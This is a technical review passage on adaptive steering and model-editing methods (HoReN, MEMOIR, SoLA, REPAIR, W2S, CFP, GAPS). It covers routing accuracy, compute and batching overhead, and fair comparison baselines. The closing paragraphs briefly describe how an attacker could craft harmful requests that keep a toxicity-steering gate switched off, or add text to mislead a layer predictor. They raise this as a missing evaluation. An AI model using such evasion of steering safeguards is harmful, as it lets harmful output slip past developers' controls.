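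The proof doesn't cover HoReN's own update, which moves the query only part of the way and rescales it, but experiments show the same danger. Locality was about 0.95 with two updates, 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more. Generalization was already close to its peak after one update.

### The test with 50,000 edits

In the largest test, Fang and colleagues applied 50,000 ZsRE-style edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, while locality fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.89. AlphaEdit's locality was 0.65 after 2,000 edits and 0.03 after 5,000.

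Adding edits should reduce locality somewhat, because each new key gives unrelated queries another chance to match. HoReN lost about 4 percentage points of locality after 10,000 edits. If every key were equally likely to cause a false match, independently of the others, the loss would grow to about 18 points after 50,000 edits. The actual loss was 11 points, perhaps because many new keys lie close to old ones and add few new false matches.

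HoReN did worse on WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. After 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.99, but generalization was 0.75 and locality 0.65. Fang and colleagues suggest that more complex prompts add noise to the keys. The result also shows how much the ZsRE scores depend on questions being easy to recognize as unrelated.

The choice of tokens for the key, like the threshold, trades generalization against locality. On ZsRE with 1,000 edits, using the last 30% of tokens or fewer gave a generalization of 0.47–0.67, because the key captured too little of the question. Using 80% or more lowered locality to 0.74–0.84, which Fang and colleagues attribute to opening words that many unrelated questions share.

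HoReN's paper doesn't include MEMOIR, and published scores for the same baseline differ too much to compare the two methods across papers. After 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B, WISE's reliability is 0.66 in the MEMOIR paper, 0.55 in HoReN and 0.45 in REPAIR. GRACE's generalization in the same papers is 0.37, 0.02 and 0.08, respectively. Different radius settings may explain part of the difference for GRACE. Wang and colleagues tried three values for MEMOIR's comparison and reported the best, while Fang and colleagues started from a radius of 1.

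### Other ways to decide

SoLA edits several layers but selects which edit to apply only once, in the first edited layer. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) give each edit its own LoRA module, a pair of small matrices that adds a correction to a layer's output. The first edited layer measures the distance between the hidden state of the prompt's last token and the nearest stored key. If the distance is below 0.01, that key's module becomes active there and in all later edited layers. This prevents the layers from applying different edits, but a mistake in the first one affects them all.

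SoLA never changes a key after storing it. An earlier method, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. On a set of court documents, Luo and colleagues found that more updates to these centres led to more mismatches between queries and modules and lower accuracy on both edited and unedited documents.

Fixed keys and separate modules also make edits easy to undo. An unedited model said that the star Nu Cancri was in Hydra, and an edit corrected this to Cancer. After Luo and colleagues deleted the key, the model answered "Hydra" again. They showed this on four edits and checked that a fifth, whose key they kept, still worked. Deleting a key from HoReN should have the same effect. In MEMOIR, deleting a mask would stop the router from selecting the edit, but the edit's changes would remain in columns that other edits use.

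REPAIR extends WISE to several memory pools and trains the scores on which routing depends. It computes WISE's score for each pool and uses the pool with the highest score if that exceeds a threshold. If e is the score of an edited question and u the score of an unrelated one, training minimizes

loss = max(0, u − γ₁) + max(0, γ₂ − e) + max(0, γ − (e − u))

For Llama-3, γ₁ is 2, γ₂ is 20 and γ is 10. If u is 5 and e is 18, the three terms are 3, 2 and 0, so the loss is 5. The loss is zero when u is at most 2 and e is at least 20, which leaves a wide gap in which to set the threshold. But the loss only separates edited questions from unrelated ones. It doesn't directly train the router to choose the right pool, because no term compares the pools with each other.

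After 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3, REPAIR scored 0.68 on reliability, 0.65 on generalization and 0.89 on locality, compared with 0.45, 0.44 and 0.51 for WISE. REPAIR also checks its edits regularly, removes the pool with the highest error rate and retrains on the failed examples, so the gain doesn't come from the routing loss alone.

Routing can also select a change to the hidden state, which brings editing close to steering. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, store the hidden state of each edited question's last token and find the most similar one for a new query. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, their method, RILKE, changes the current hidden state h to

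h′ = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

R selects a small number of directions in the hidden state, and A and b set the new values along them. All three are specific to the selected edit or group of edits.

Even when the router chooses correctly, a reworded question produces a slightly different h, so the intervention could still fail. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise to h during training and penalize changes in the model's predictions. Similar edits can share an intervention to save memory. A query that matches the wrong edit in the group still activates the right intervention, but that intervention must produce a different answer for each edit.

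| Method | What the router compares | What becomes active |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Distance to stored hidden states | One replacement state |
| WISE | How far the edited copy would change the output | A copy that holds all edits |
| MEMOIR | Overlap with stored masks | The memory columns of one edit |
| HoReN | Cosine similarity after one refinement | The value vector of one edit |
| SoLA | Distance to stored keys in the first edited layer | One module in all edited layers |
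| REPAIR | WISE's score for each pool | One pool of edits |
| RILKE | Cosine similarity to stored questions | The intervention for one edit or group |

### Queries that need two edits, and answers that change topic

A question may depend on two edits. Suppose one edit changes the head of a company to Anna, and another changes Anna's birthplace to Lisbon. To say where the head of the company was born, the model needs both facts, but MEMOIR, HoReN and SoLA each activate only the best-matching edit.

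A prompt that asks about both the Olympics and the head of the company, the subjects of the two edits in the earlier example, might have the mask {2, 5, 8, 9, 12}. Its overlap with each edit's mask is 0.6, so both edits reach the threshold, but MEMOIR would activate only one. Activating both sets of columns would be a simple change, but each edit was trained to work with only its own columns active.

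WISE and REPAIR store many edits in one memory, so a query could in principle use two of them together. ELDER, another editor that Luo and colleagues describe, activates several shared modules at once, which can cause new edits to interfere with old ones.

Two edits can also contradict each other. If the same question later receives a new answer, HoReN adds a second entry and keeps the old one. Both entries have the same key because the question is unchanged, and the matching rule does not favour the newer one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that HoReN treats edits as independent, and they leave conflicts over time and reasoning across several edits to future work.

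Neither the MEMOIR paper nor the HoReN paper tests questions that need two separate edits. RippleEdits comes closest, but its questions follow from a single edit. For example, if an edit moves the Academy Award for Best Picture to the Wassoulou Empire, the model should then say the award is in Africa. After 100 edits, MEMOIR scored only 0.20 on such questions and AlphaEdit 0.22.

Neither paper tests changes of topic during an answer, either. MEMOIR computes one mask from the whole prompt and uses it for every token, and HoReN adds its value vector only at the prompt's last token. If a user asks for a summary of recent sporting events, the answer may mention the Olympics several sentences in, even though the prompt did not. WISE scores each token separately and could apply a relevant edit at that point, but its gate could then switch on and off mid-answer, like the token-level gates used for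 steering.

ZsRE cannot reveal such failures because its answers are a few words long. HoReN was also tested on UnKE, which has answers of several sentences, but each answer comes from a single edit. A better test would store two edits that each work alone, then ask for both facts in one prompt. A second version would mention only the first subject in the prompt and lead the model to mention the other in its answer.

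## How much extra computation does online selection take?

Every gate, predictor and router adds computation to the model's own. Developers do some of this work once, before deployment, and the rest recurs for every prompt or token. The selector's stored data also takes up memory. On a server that handles many requests at once, a selector can also slow down processing, and this slowdown can outweigh the rest of the overhead combined.

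### Operations per token

For scale, a forward pass through a model with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers takes about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads, which grow with the length of the text.

| Task | Calculation | Operations | Share of a one-token forward pass |
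|---|---|---|---|
| One dot product (CFP) | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Neuron gates (GAPS) | about 20 × 4,096 | 82,000 | 0.0005% |
| Comparison with 50,000 stored keys | 2 × 4,096 × 50,000 | 4.1 × 10^8 | 2.6% |
| Encoding with 65,536 features | 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 | 5.4 × 10^8 | 3.4% |

CFP uses one dot product to check each token's alignment. *Right Token, Right Time* gives a similar estimate for this check, 5,000 to 8,000 operations, compared with 5 to 16 billion for a forward pass. CLABS adds only a few sums and a random draw.

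CFP adds so little computation because it needs the sparse autoencoder only before deployment, to build its direction. A gate that needs the feature values themselves, such as the paper's control gate based on reconstruction accuracy, has to run the autoencoder's encoder at every token. The encoder compares the hidden state with one learned direction per feature, which adds about 3% to the computation with 65,536 features.

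GAPS, which determines for each neuron whether to steer it, stores six numbers per neuron: a mean, a variance and a precomputed constant for each of its two bell curves. At a width of 4,096, that is 24,576 numbers, or about 49 kilobytes at two bytes each. Fereidouni and colleagues compute the log-height of both curves and convert the result into a probability. This takes a fixed number of operations per neuron, assumed to be 20 in the table. The gate could skip the conversion and compare the two heights directly.

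A memory lookup takes more computation as the number of edits grows. HoReN, the editor that matches queries to stored keys, goes through its list three times, twice to compare the query with every key and once to average the keys. With 50,000 edits and keys as wide as the hidden state, that takes about 7.7% of the computation in a one-token forward pass. But Fang and colleagues do this lookup only once per prompt, so for a 100-token prompt with a 100-token answer it adds about 0.04% to the total computation. The relative increase in memory is larger. At two bytes per number, 50,000 keys and their value vectors occupy about 820 megabytes, or 5% of the space that the model's weights need.

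### Searching for a layer or predicting it

A selector could also try every layer on each new prompt. Measuring steerability the way Gadgil and colleagues do would take one forward pass without steering and one for each of six non-zero strengths at each of 32 layers, or 193 passes in total. For a 200-token prompt, that means processing 38,600 tokens before the answer begins.

The vector changes only the prompt's last token, so the system could process the other tokens once, reuse the results, and reprocess only the last token in each trial. The 193 trials would then take about as much computation as reading the 200-token prompt once. The vector doesn't affect the layers below the one it steers, so the system could also start each trial at that layer, which would roughly halve the trials' computation.

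Scoring the trials remains the main obstacle even with these shortcuts. Measuring steerability requires two given answers to compare, and an ordinary request doesn't include them. The system would have to write a full answer for every setting and then judge them all. Practical selectors therefore run the trials before deployment, on prompts with known answers, and learn to predict the result for new prompts.

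Gadgil and colleagues report these times for W2S, their layer predictor, on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor (GPU). The sweep and training times are for one behaviour:

| Model and vector | Layer sweep | Training, fixed layer | Training, W2S | Per example, fixed layer | Per example, W2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CAA | 7 h | 0 s | 0.80 s | 2.01 s | 2.24 s |
| Llama, L2S | 8 h | 0.82 s | 27.04 s | 2.21 s | 2.35 s |
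| Qwen, CAA | 11 h | 0 s | 0.81 s | 2.71 s | 3.20 s |
| Qwen, L2S | 13 h | 0.82 s | 33.61 s | 3.01 s | 3.15 s |

W2S needs the same sweep as a tuned fixed layer, because both methods steer the same prompts at every layer. Training takes longer with L2S, which predicts a steering direction for each prompt, because it involves training a direction network for every layer instead of just one. For Llama, the total is 32 × 0.82 + 0.80 = 27.04 seconds.

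The sweep times are equal only if both methods use the same number of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues found stable layers for CAA with 50 questions per behaviour, whereas W2S trains on 400 prompts. A sweep over 50 prompts would take under an hour for Llama. A developer who reuses a published layer needs no sweep.

The extra time per example, 0.14 to 0.49 seconds, is also hard to interpret. The 2.01 seconds probably cover all seven steering strengths, because multiplying 2.01 seconds by 32 layers and 400 prompts gives 7.1 hours, almost exactly the reported length of the sweep. If so, a deployed model that uses one strength would take about 0.3 seconds, and W2S would add 0.23 seconds. At 2.01 seconds per layer, trying every layer on a new prompt without shortcuts would take about 64 seconds.

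Gates that keep the layer fixed take less preparation. GAPS computes its statistics in one pass over the same examples used to compute the steering vector. CFP and CLABS need a threshold or a bias for each budget, and *Right Token, Right Time* finds it by bisection, a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible values. Each step of the search generates up to 128 tokens for each of 100 prompts, or at most 12,800 in total.

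### Delays that operation counts miss

W2S has to encode the prompt before it can choose a layer, and its main encoder runs on OpenAI's servers, so the delay also depends on the network. The encoder and the predictor perform similar computation in all four rows of the table, yet the extra time varies by a factor of more than three. Network delay or measurement noise may explain this.

This delay comes before the first token, where users notice it most. A server could hide part of it by processing the prompt while it waits for the embedding, since only the last token depends on the chosen layer. A smaller encoder on the same machine would avoid the network delay, but it would improve steerability less. BERT, for example, has about 110 million parameters, so encoding a prompt with it takes roughly 1.4% as many operations as processing the prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model.

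Backtracking takes much more computation than the check that triggers it. Rewriting 10 tokens, as in the method from Cheng and colleagues, takes as many operations as about 20 million dot products. The method backtracks at most once per answer, so it adds at most 20% to the computation needed to generate a 50-token answer and 2% for a 500-token answer.

### Serving many requests at once

Servers usually process requests in batches. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once per step for the whole batch. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave between steps.

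Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured what steering does to the speed of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and mathematics problems as prompts. The table shows tokens per second, with the loss relative to no steering:

| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
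|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 (−11%) | 58.6 (−14%) | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| All layers | 53.3 (−21%) | 56.8 (−16%) | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 (−34%) | 52.3 (−23%) | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

Adding a vector at one layer increases this model's operations by only about a millionth, but it reduced speed by 4% to 14%, so the arithmetic accounts for almost none of the slowdown. In the batch tests, steering all 28 layers reduced speed by only about 2 percentage points more than steering one, which suggests that most of the slowdown is a fixed overhead from intercepting the computation. That overhead would probably be a smaller share of the running time in a larger model.

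This test used fixed sites, and the vectors were all zeros so that the answers stayed the same length. The figures therefore measure the overhead of the steering software without any selection. A gate such as CFP or GAPS would add more overhead, which could also be much larger than expected from its operation count.

Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering tools, pyreft and repeng. In that comparison, EasySteer used continuous batching, while the older tools used fixed batches of 256 and 64 requests. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) warns that speeds under the two kinds of batching are fundamentally different quantities. With a single long request, EasySteer was only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the older tools, so most of its advantage comes from serving many requests efficiently.

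Losing batching would be far worse than losing 10% of the speed. Without steering, vLLM generated 7,563 tokens per second in a batch and 67.8 for a single request, a ratio of about 110. *RW-TTT* (2026) shows that throughput can drop this way even when the overhead for a single request is small. It serves models that update a private state for each request while they run. The extra work took only 1.4% of the time for a single request, but throughput fell sharply when the server could not batch requests with different states. Grouping compatible requests recovered most of the lost throughput, bringing it to 226 tokens per second, and the full system reached 275.

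*Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that fill in blanks over several steps. Running 16 requests in one shared forward pass gave 16 times the throughput of a single request, but running a separate pass for each gave much lower throughput.

### Different sites in the same batch

Prompts that need different sites can still share a forward pass. Suppose three requests need steering at layers 10, 13 and 20. The server runs all three through every layer. After each layer, it adds a table to the activations, with one row per request. A row holds the steering vector if its request needs steering at that layer, and zeros otherwise. Adding a row at all 32 layers takes about 260,000 operations per token, or 0.002% of a forward pass. The actual overhead is roughly 6% to 12% in a batch, judging by EasySteer's all-layer test, which used vectors of zeros. Neuron masks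 work the same way, because a mask only changes the numbers in a row.

The software has to support online selection. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for vLLM that lets developers set the steering layers and the vector separately for each request. By default, the add-on builds steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server can replay without launching each one separately. Ordinary hooks, which are small functions that run after a layer, work only without these graphs. The paper describes the slowdown during generation only as small and advises developers to use as few hooks as possible.

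A recorded sequence of operations is easiest to reuse if it is identical for every token. A gate can keep it identical by multiplying the vector by 0 or 1 and always adding the result, instead of running different code depending on its decision. Editors such as SoLA, which give each edit its own small matrices, are harder to batch than steering because the server has to apply different matrices to different requests.

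Steering only the prompt also limits the slowdown. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors that act on a few tokens at the beginning or end of the prompt. The steps that generate the answer then need no intervention, but such a method can't respond to what the model writes.

To avoid repeating work, servers cache results for earlier tokens, and those results depend on where steering took place. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used hooks in vLLM, which cut experiments from several hours with research tools to tens of minutes, but vLLM left out the steering whenever it recomputed part of its cache. An online selector would have to record its choice for every token so that the server could reproduce it when recomputing. Two requests with the same opening text also can't share cached results for that text if they were steered differently there.

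Methods that pause generation to check the text can leave part of a batch idle. *STARS* (2025) describes this problem for methods that use a separate model to score segments of an answer. If the segments have different lengths, every request waits until the longest segment is finished. STARS avoids this by checking all requests after the same number of tokens. Cheng and colleagues' probes run inside the normal forward pass and don't need this pause, but a request that backtracks stays in the batch longer.

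Deja Vu, a 2023 system for speeding up inference, also predicts which parts of a network matter for an input. It uses small predictors to guess which attention heads and MLP neurons are needed for the current input, so that the model can skip the rest. The predictors run while an earlier layer is still computing, to avoid delaying the model.

Batching reduces the computation saved by skipping neurons. If each request needs a random 10% of the neurons, a batch of 16 needs about 81% of them (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81). Real requests share more neurons than random selections do, so the true share would be lower. Selecting neurons for steering doesn't have this problem, because the model computes all of them anyway and the mask determines only which ones to change.

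## How can adaptive and fixed selection be compared fairly?

An online selector can beat a fixed site for reasons unrelated to adapting to the input. The developers may have picked a poor fixed site, or the selector may intervene more often. Ruling out these explanations requires testing five conditions on the same new inputs: no intervention, a random selector, the best fixed site, the adaptive selector and the oracle.

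### What each difference measures

In the earlier example with two equally common types of prompt, steering at layer 10 has an effect of 2 on type A prompts and 0.5 on type B prompts, while steering at layer 20 has effects of 0 and 1.5. The average effect is 1.00 for a layer picked at random, 1.25 for layer 10 on every prompt, 1.45 for a selector that picks the better layer 80% of the time, and 1.75 for the oracle.

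| Difference | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed − no steering | 1.25 | The effect of steering without adaptation |
| Best fixed − random | 0.25 | The value of finding one good site for all inputs |
| Adaptive − random | 0.45 | Whether the selector does better than chance |
| Adaptive − best fixed | 0.20 | The gain from adapting |
| Oracle − best fixed | 0.50 | The most that adapting could gain |
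| Oracle − adaptive | 0.30 | The loss from the selector's mistakes |

The selector that is right 60% of the time (1.15) does better than the random selector but worse than always choosing layer 10, so beating chance isn't enough to justify adaptive selection.

The fixed site needs to be tuned on as much data as the selector. A "selector" that always chose layer 10 would beat layer 20, which averages 0.75, by 0.50 without adapting to anything. Real gaps between neighbouring layers can be just as misleading. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its F1 score was 82.10 with steering at layer 27, 88.64 at layer 30 and 72.40 at layer 31, the last layer. A method compared only with layer 31 could gain about 16 points by always steering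 at layer 30.

The random selector should use each site as often as the adaptive one does. Suppose a selector picks layer 10 for 90% of prompts, whatever their type. It averages 1.20 and beats a uniform random choice, but only because it favours the layer that is better on average. Shuffling its choices among the prompts would show this, because the average would still be 1.20.

The same applies to how often a method intervenes. Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering a random half of the tokens can reduce toxicity almost as well as steering all of them, so a gate that steers half the tokens regardless of the text could beat one that steers a tenth.

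### Three ways to match methods

One option is to let each method alter the same share of tokens, as *Right Token, Right Time* does for CLABS and its rivals. This isolates the choice of tokens, but the methods can still differ in how much they change behaviour. In the paper's test of steering Gemma 2 2B against toxicity at a 20% budget, one judge preferred the high-entropy gate's answers to the unsteered ones 58.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for CFP and 52.5% for CLABS. Yet the entropy gate had one of the weakest effects on behaviour at small budgets, so ranking by answer quality alone would have put one of the least effective gates first. The paper attributes the gate's high rating to how lightly it intervenes, although that would explain a rate near 50% better than one well above it.

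Another option is to allow each method the same loss of capability. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the ranking can depend on the capability test. Fereidouni and colleagues took this approach for GAPS by limiting the damage to perplexity and MMLU. In their concept-removal experiments, the neuron gates improved the trade-off with perplexity on Gemma-3 but made almost no difference to MMLU. On Qwen-3, the perplexity gains were modest and the MMLU gains were clearer.

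The third option is to match total computation, which should include the work done before deployment. If a layer predictor such as W2S learns from a sweep over 400 prompts, the fixed baseline should be able to use the same sweep, for instance to find a good pair of layers. At run time, it is better to match measured speed than operation counts. Alvi and colleagues measured 14.29 milliseconds per token without steering, 14.63 with a simple gate and 14.60 with a more elaborate one. The elaborate gate can't really be faster, so the 0.03-millisecond difference is probably measurement noise.

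The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In this invented case, a fixed rule steers tokens at regular intervals, while an adaptive gate looks for tokens where a push changes the answer most:

| Method | Tokens altered | Rise in perplexity | Extra computation | Fall in toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, light | 20% | 2% | 1% | 4 points |
| Fixed rule, heavy | 50% | 5% | 1% | 8 points |
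| Adaptive gate, deciding at every token | 20% | 5% | 10% | 6 points |
| Adaptive gate, deciding once per answer | 20% | 5% | 1% | 3 points |

If both methods alter 20% of tokens, the adaptive gate scores 6 points and the fixed rule scores 4. If both may raise perplexity by 5%, the fixed rule can steer half of the tokens and scores 8 points to the adaptive gate's 6. If both may add only 1% to the computation, the adaptive gate can decide only once per answer, and even the light fixed rule scores higher.

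A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can be accurate and still mislead a developer who has a different constraint. Plotting the intended effect against the side effects over a range of intervention strengths, as Fereidouni and colleagues also do, avoids basing the comparison on a single strength.

### A gate that yes-or-no questions cannot test

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there. Alvi and colleagues tried to reduce this in LLaVA-1.5-7B with a gate that responds to the model's uncertainty. They built the steering vector by replaying correct answers with the image masked and averaging the change in the hidden state. They then removed the part of the vector that reflects guessing from language alone.

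The simpler version of the gate steers a token if

−cos(h, v) > τ

where cos is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and the steering vector. The threshold τ is the 80th percentile of this score on answers that the model got right, so the gate should open on about 20% of such states. The entropy-gated version lowers the threshold when the model is uncertain:

τ_eff = τ − w · ê · |τ|

Here ê is the entropy of the previous token's probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets how much that entropy affects the threshold for steering. With the paper's values, τ = −0.094 and w = 0.5, the model is steered when the cosine similarity is below 0.094 if it is confident, and below 0.141 if it is very uncertain.

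At the first token of an answer there are no previous probabilities, so ê is 0 and the two gates are identical. Alvi and colleagues varied w on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image. The share of steps at which the gate fired rose from 20.8% to 75.8%, but first-token accuracy and F1 didn't change, because all of the extra steering came after the model had begun its answer with "yes" or "no". The unchanged scores therefore don't show that the entropy signal is useless or that more frequent steering is harmless.

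Captions give the gate many more tokens to act on. The table shows results for captions of up to 512 tokens:

| Gate | Steps steered | Captions with an invented object | Object mentions that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Constant threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower constant threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Entropy-gated | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |

The entropy gate reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 3 points compared with the original constant threshold, but it also fired almost three times as often. Lowering the constant threshold to match that rate produced 1.5 points of that reduction, so half of the apparent benefit of using entropy came from steering more. But more steering didn't always help. Raising w to 1 made the gate fire at 71.3% of steps and gave a slightly worse result, 29.5%.

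The remaining 1.5 points are uncertain. Alvi and colleagues call this margin modest and give no confidence intervals. They report averages over ten samples of 500 images, so the percentages of captions could be any multiple of 0.02, yet every published one is a multiple of 0.5. The true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 2 points if the figures were rounded to the nearest 0.5, or a difference of just three captions if they come from only 200.

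The entropy gate's lead over the original constant threshold grew with the length limit, from 0.5 percentage points at 64 tokens to 1.5 at 128 and 3.0 at 512. This fits the explanation that the gate needs earlier tokens to work with, but the comparison didn't match the two methods' firing rates. Longer captions also give the model more chances to invent an object under any method. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a second model, the share of captions with an invented object under the constant threshold rose from 9% at 64 tokens to 26% at 512. A gate with the same relative advantage at every length would therefore show a growing lead in percentage points.

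Both gates read the current hidden state, so both select tokens online. The study measures the value of adding entropy to an adaptive gate. Comparing adaptive selection with fixed sites would need another control, such as steering every token or every second token.

Tests that score the probability of a given answer have a similar limitation, even when the answer is long. The gate can act at every token, but the words are already fixed, so steering can't change the text that later decisions depend on. Only tests in which the model writes its own answer can measure this feedback. W2S chooses a layer once, before the answer begins, so a single-token test at least includes that choice.

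### What the main studies compare

The table shows which conditions the main steering studies include. "No" means that the condition is missing from a study's main comparisons.

| Method | Model sizes | Fixed baseline | Random control | Oracle | Unfamiliar inputs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2S | 7B, 14B, 32B | Best layer for each behaviour | No | Best layer for each prompt | Added instructions | Given answers, written ones only for text quality |
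| Nelwan and Wicaksono's predictor | Two of 8B | Best layer, or three best layers | Best layers for another prompt | Best layers for each prompt | No | Yes or no |
| GAPS | 1.7B, 4B | Neurons chosen in advance | No | No | Only for capability | Written completions |
| CLABS | 2B, 8B | Every token, at an untuned layer | Random tokens at the same rate | No | General instructions, for text quality | Up to 256 tokens |
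| Entropy gate | Two of 7B | Constant threshold, at a tuned layer | No | No | General image tests | Up to 512 tokens |

Only the studies of layers include an oracle, which is practical because a model has only a few dozen layers. An answer of 128 tokens allows 2^128 choices of which tokens to steer, too many to try. Researchers could still get a rough upper bound by dividing the answer into four parts and trying all 16 combinations of steered and unsteered parts.

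Some of the missing controls would take little work. For example, Gadgil and colleagues could shuffle W2S's predicted layers across the test prompts without training anything new. If the shuffled layers did as well as the original predictions, the gain would come from using a better mix of layers rather than from matching layers to prompts.

Editing studies also need to vary the number of edits, because both storage and routing can get worse as edits accumulate. The largest MEMOIR test stored 15,000 edits in an 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest HoReN test stored 50,000 in a model of the same size. Both papers test reworded queries and unrelated ones, including harder unrelated queries that share a subject with an edit.

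An oracle router for these editors would always select the edit that applies, if any. Suppose an editor fails on a reworded question with its ordinary router. If it still fails with the oracle, the problem is in the stored change. If it succeeds, the ordinary router must have missed the edit or chosen the wrong one.

### Prompting as a baseline

Comparing an adaptive selector with a fixed one doesn't show whether either is worth using, because a developer could instead write an instruction in the prompt. A prompt instruction needs no access to the model's internal states, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that its effect can also vary from token to token.

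*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with a range of steering methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into the answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

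Prompting did better than every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive, but later work suggests that this was partly because the features were poorly chosen. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features by how well their activity matched users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept only features with a strong estimated effect on the output and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA fine-tuning but fell short of prompting.

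Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their selection procedure on one layer and seven of eleven forums, and held out another layer and the remaining four forums for testing. A similar split would suit studies of site selection because it tests whether the procedure works at a layer not used to design it.

They also argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. *Right Token, Right Time* used what it calls base models, which normally lack that training. On those models, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than prompting did, except at the smallest budgets. The effect on answer quality depended on the target. When the goal was to make Gemma less toxic, the judges preferred the prompted answers to the unsteered ones 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the two gates. When the goal was fear, they preferred the prompted answers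 48% to 50% of the time, compared with 45% to 47% for the gates at a 50% budget.

### Larger models, conversations and misleading inputs

The steering studies in the table cover models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their main tests use single prompts, so they don't show how an adaptive selector behaves late in a long conversation. A per-prompt selector would need a rule for how much of the earlier conversation to use, and a token-level gate would operate on hidden states shaped by thousands of earlier tokens. A test could ask the same question in the first turn and again in the twentieth, and compare the adaptive selector's lead over the best fixed site at each turn.

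None of the main tests uses inputs written to mislead the selector. The toxic prompts used for GAPS and the "adversarial" image questions used for the entropy gate are meant to make the model fail, not the gate. An attacker who knew how CFP works could look for harmful requests whose hidden states appear well aligned, so that the gate stays off. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the input might be enough to change which layer a layer predictor chooses.

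An adversarial prompt can't change the location of a fixed site, although steering there may still fail. Each attack should therefore also be tested against the best fixed site. If both methods fail, the model may be hard to steer on that prompt, but if only the adaptive one fails, the selector is probably the cause.
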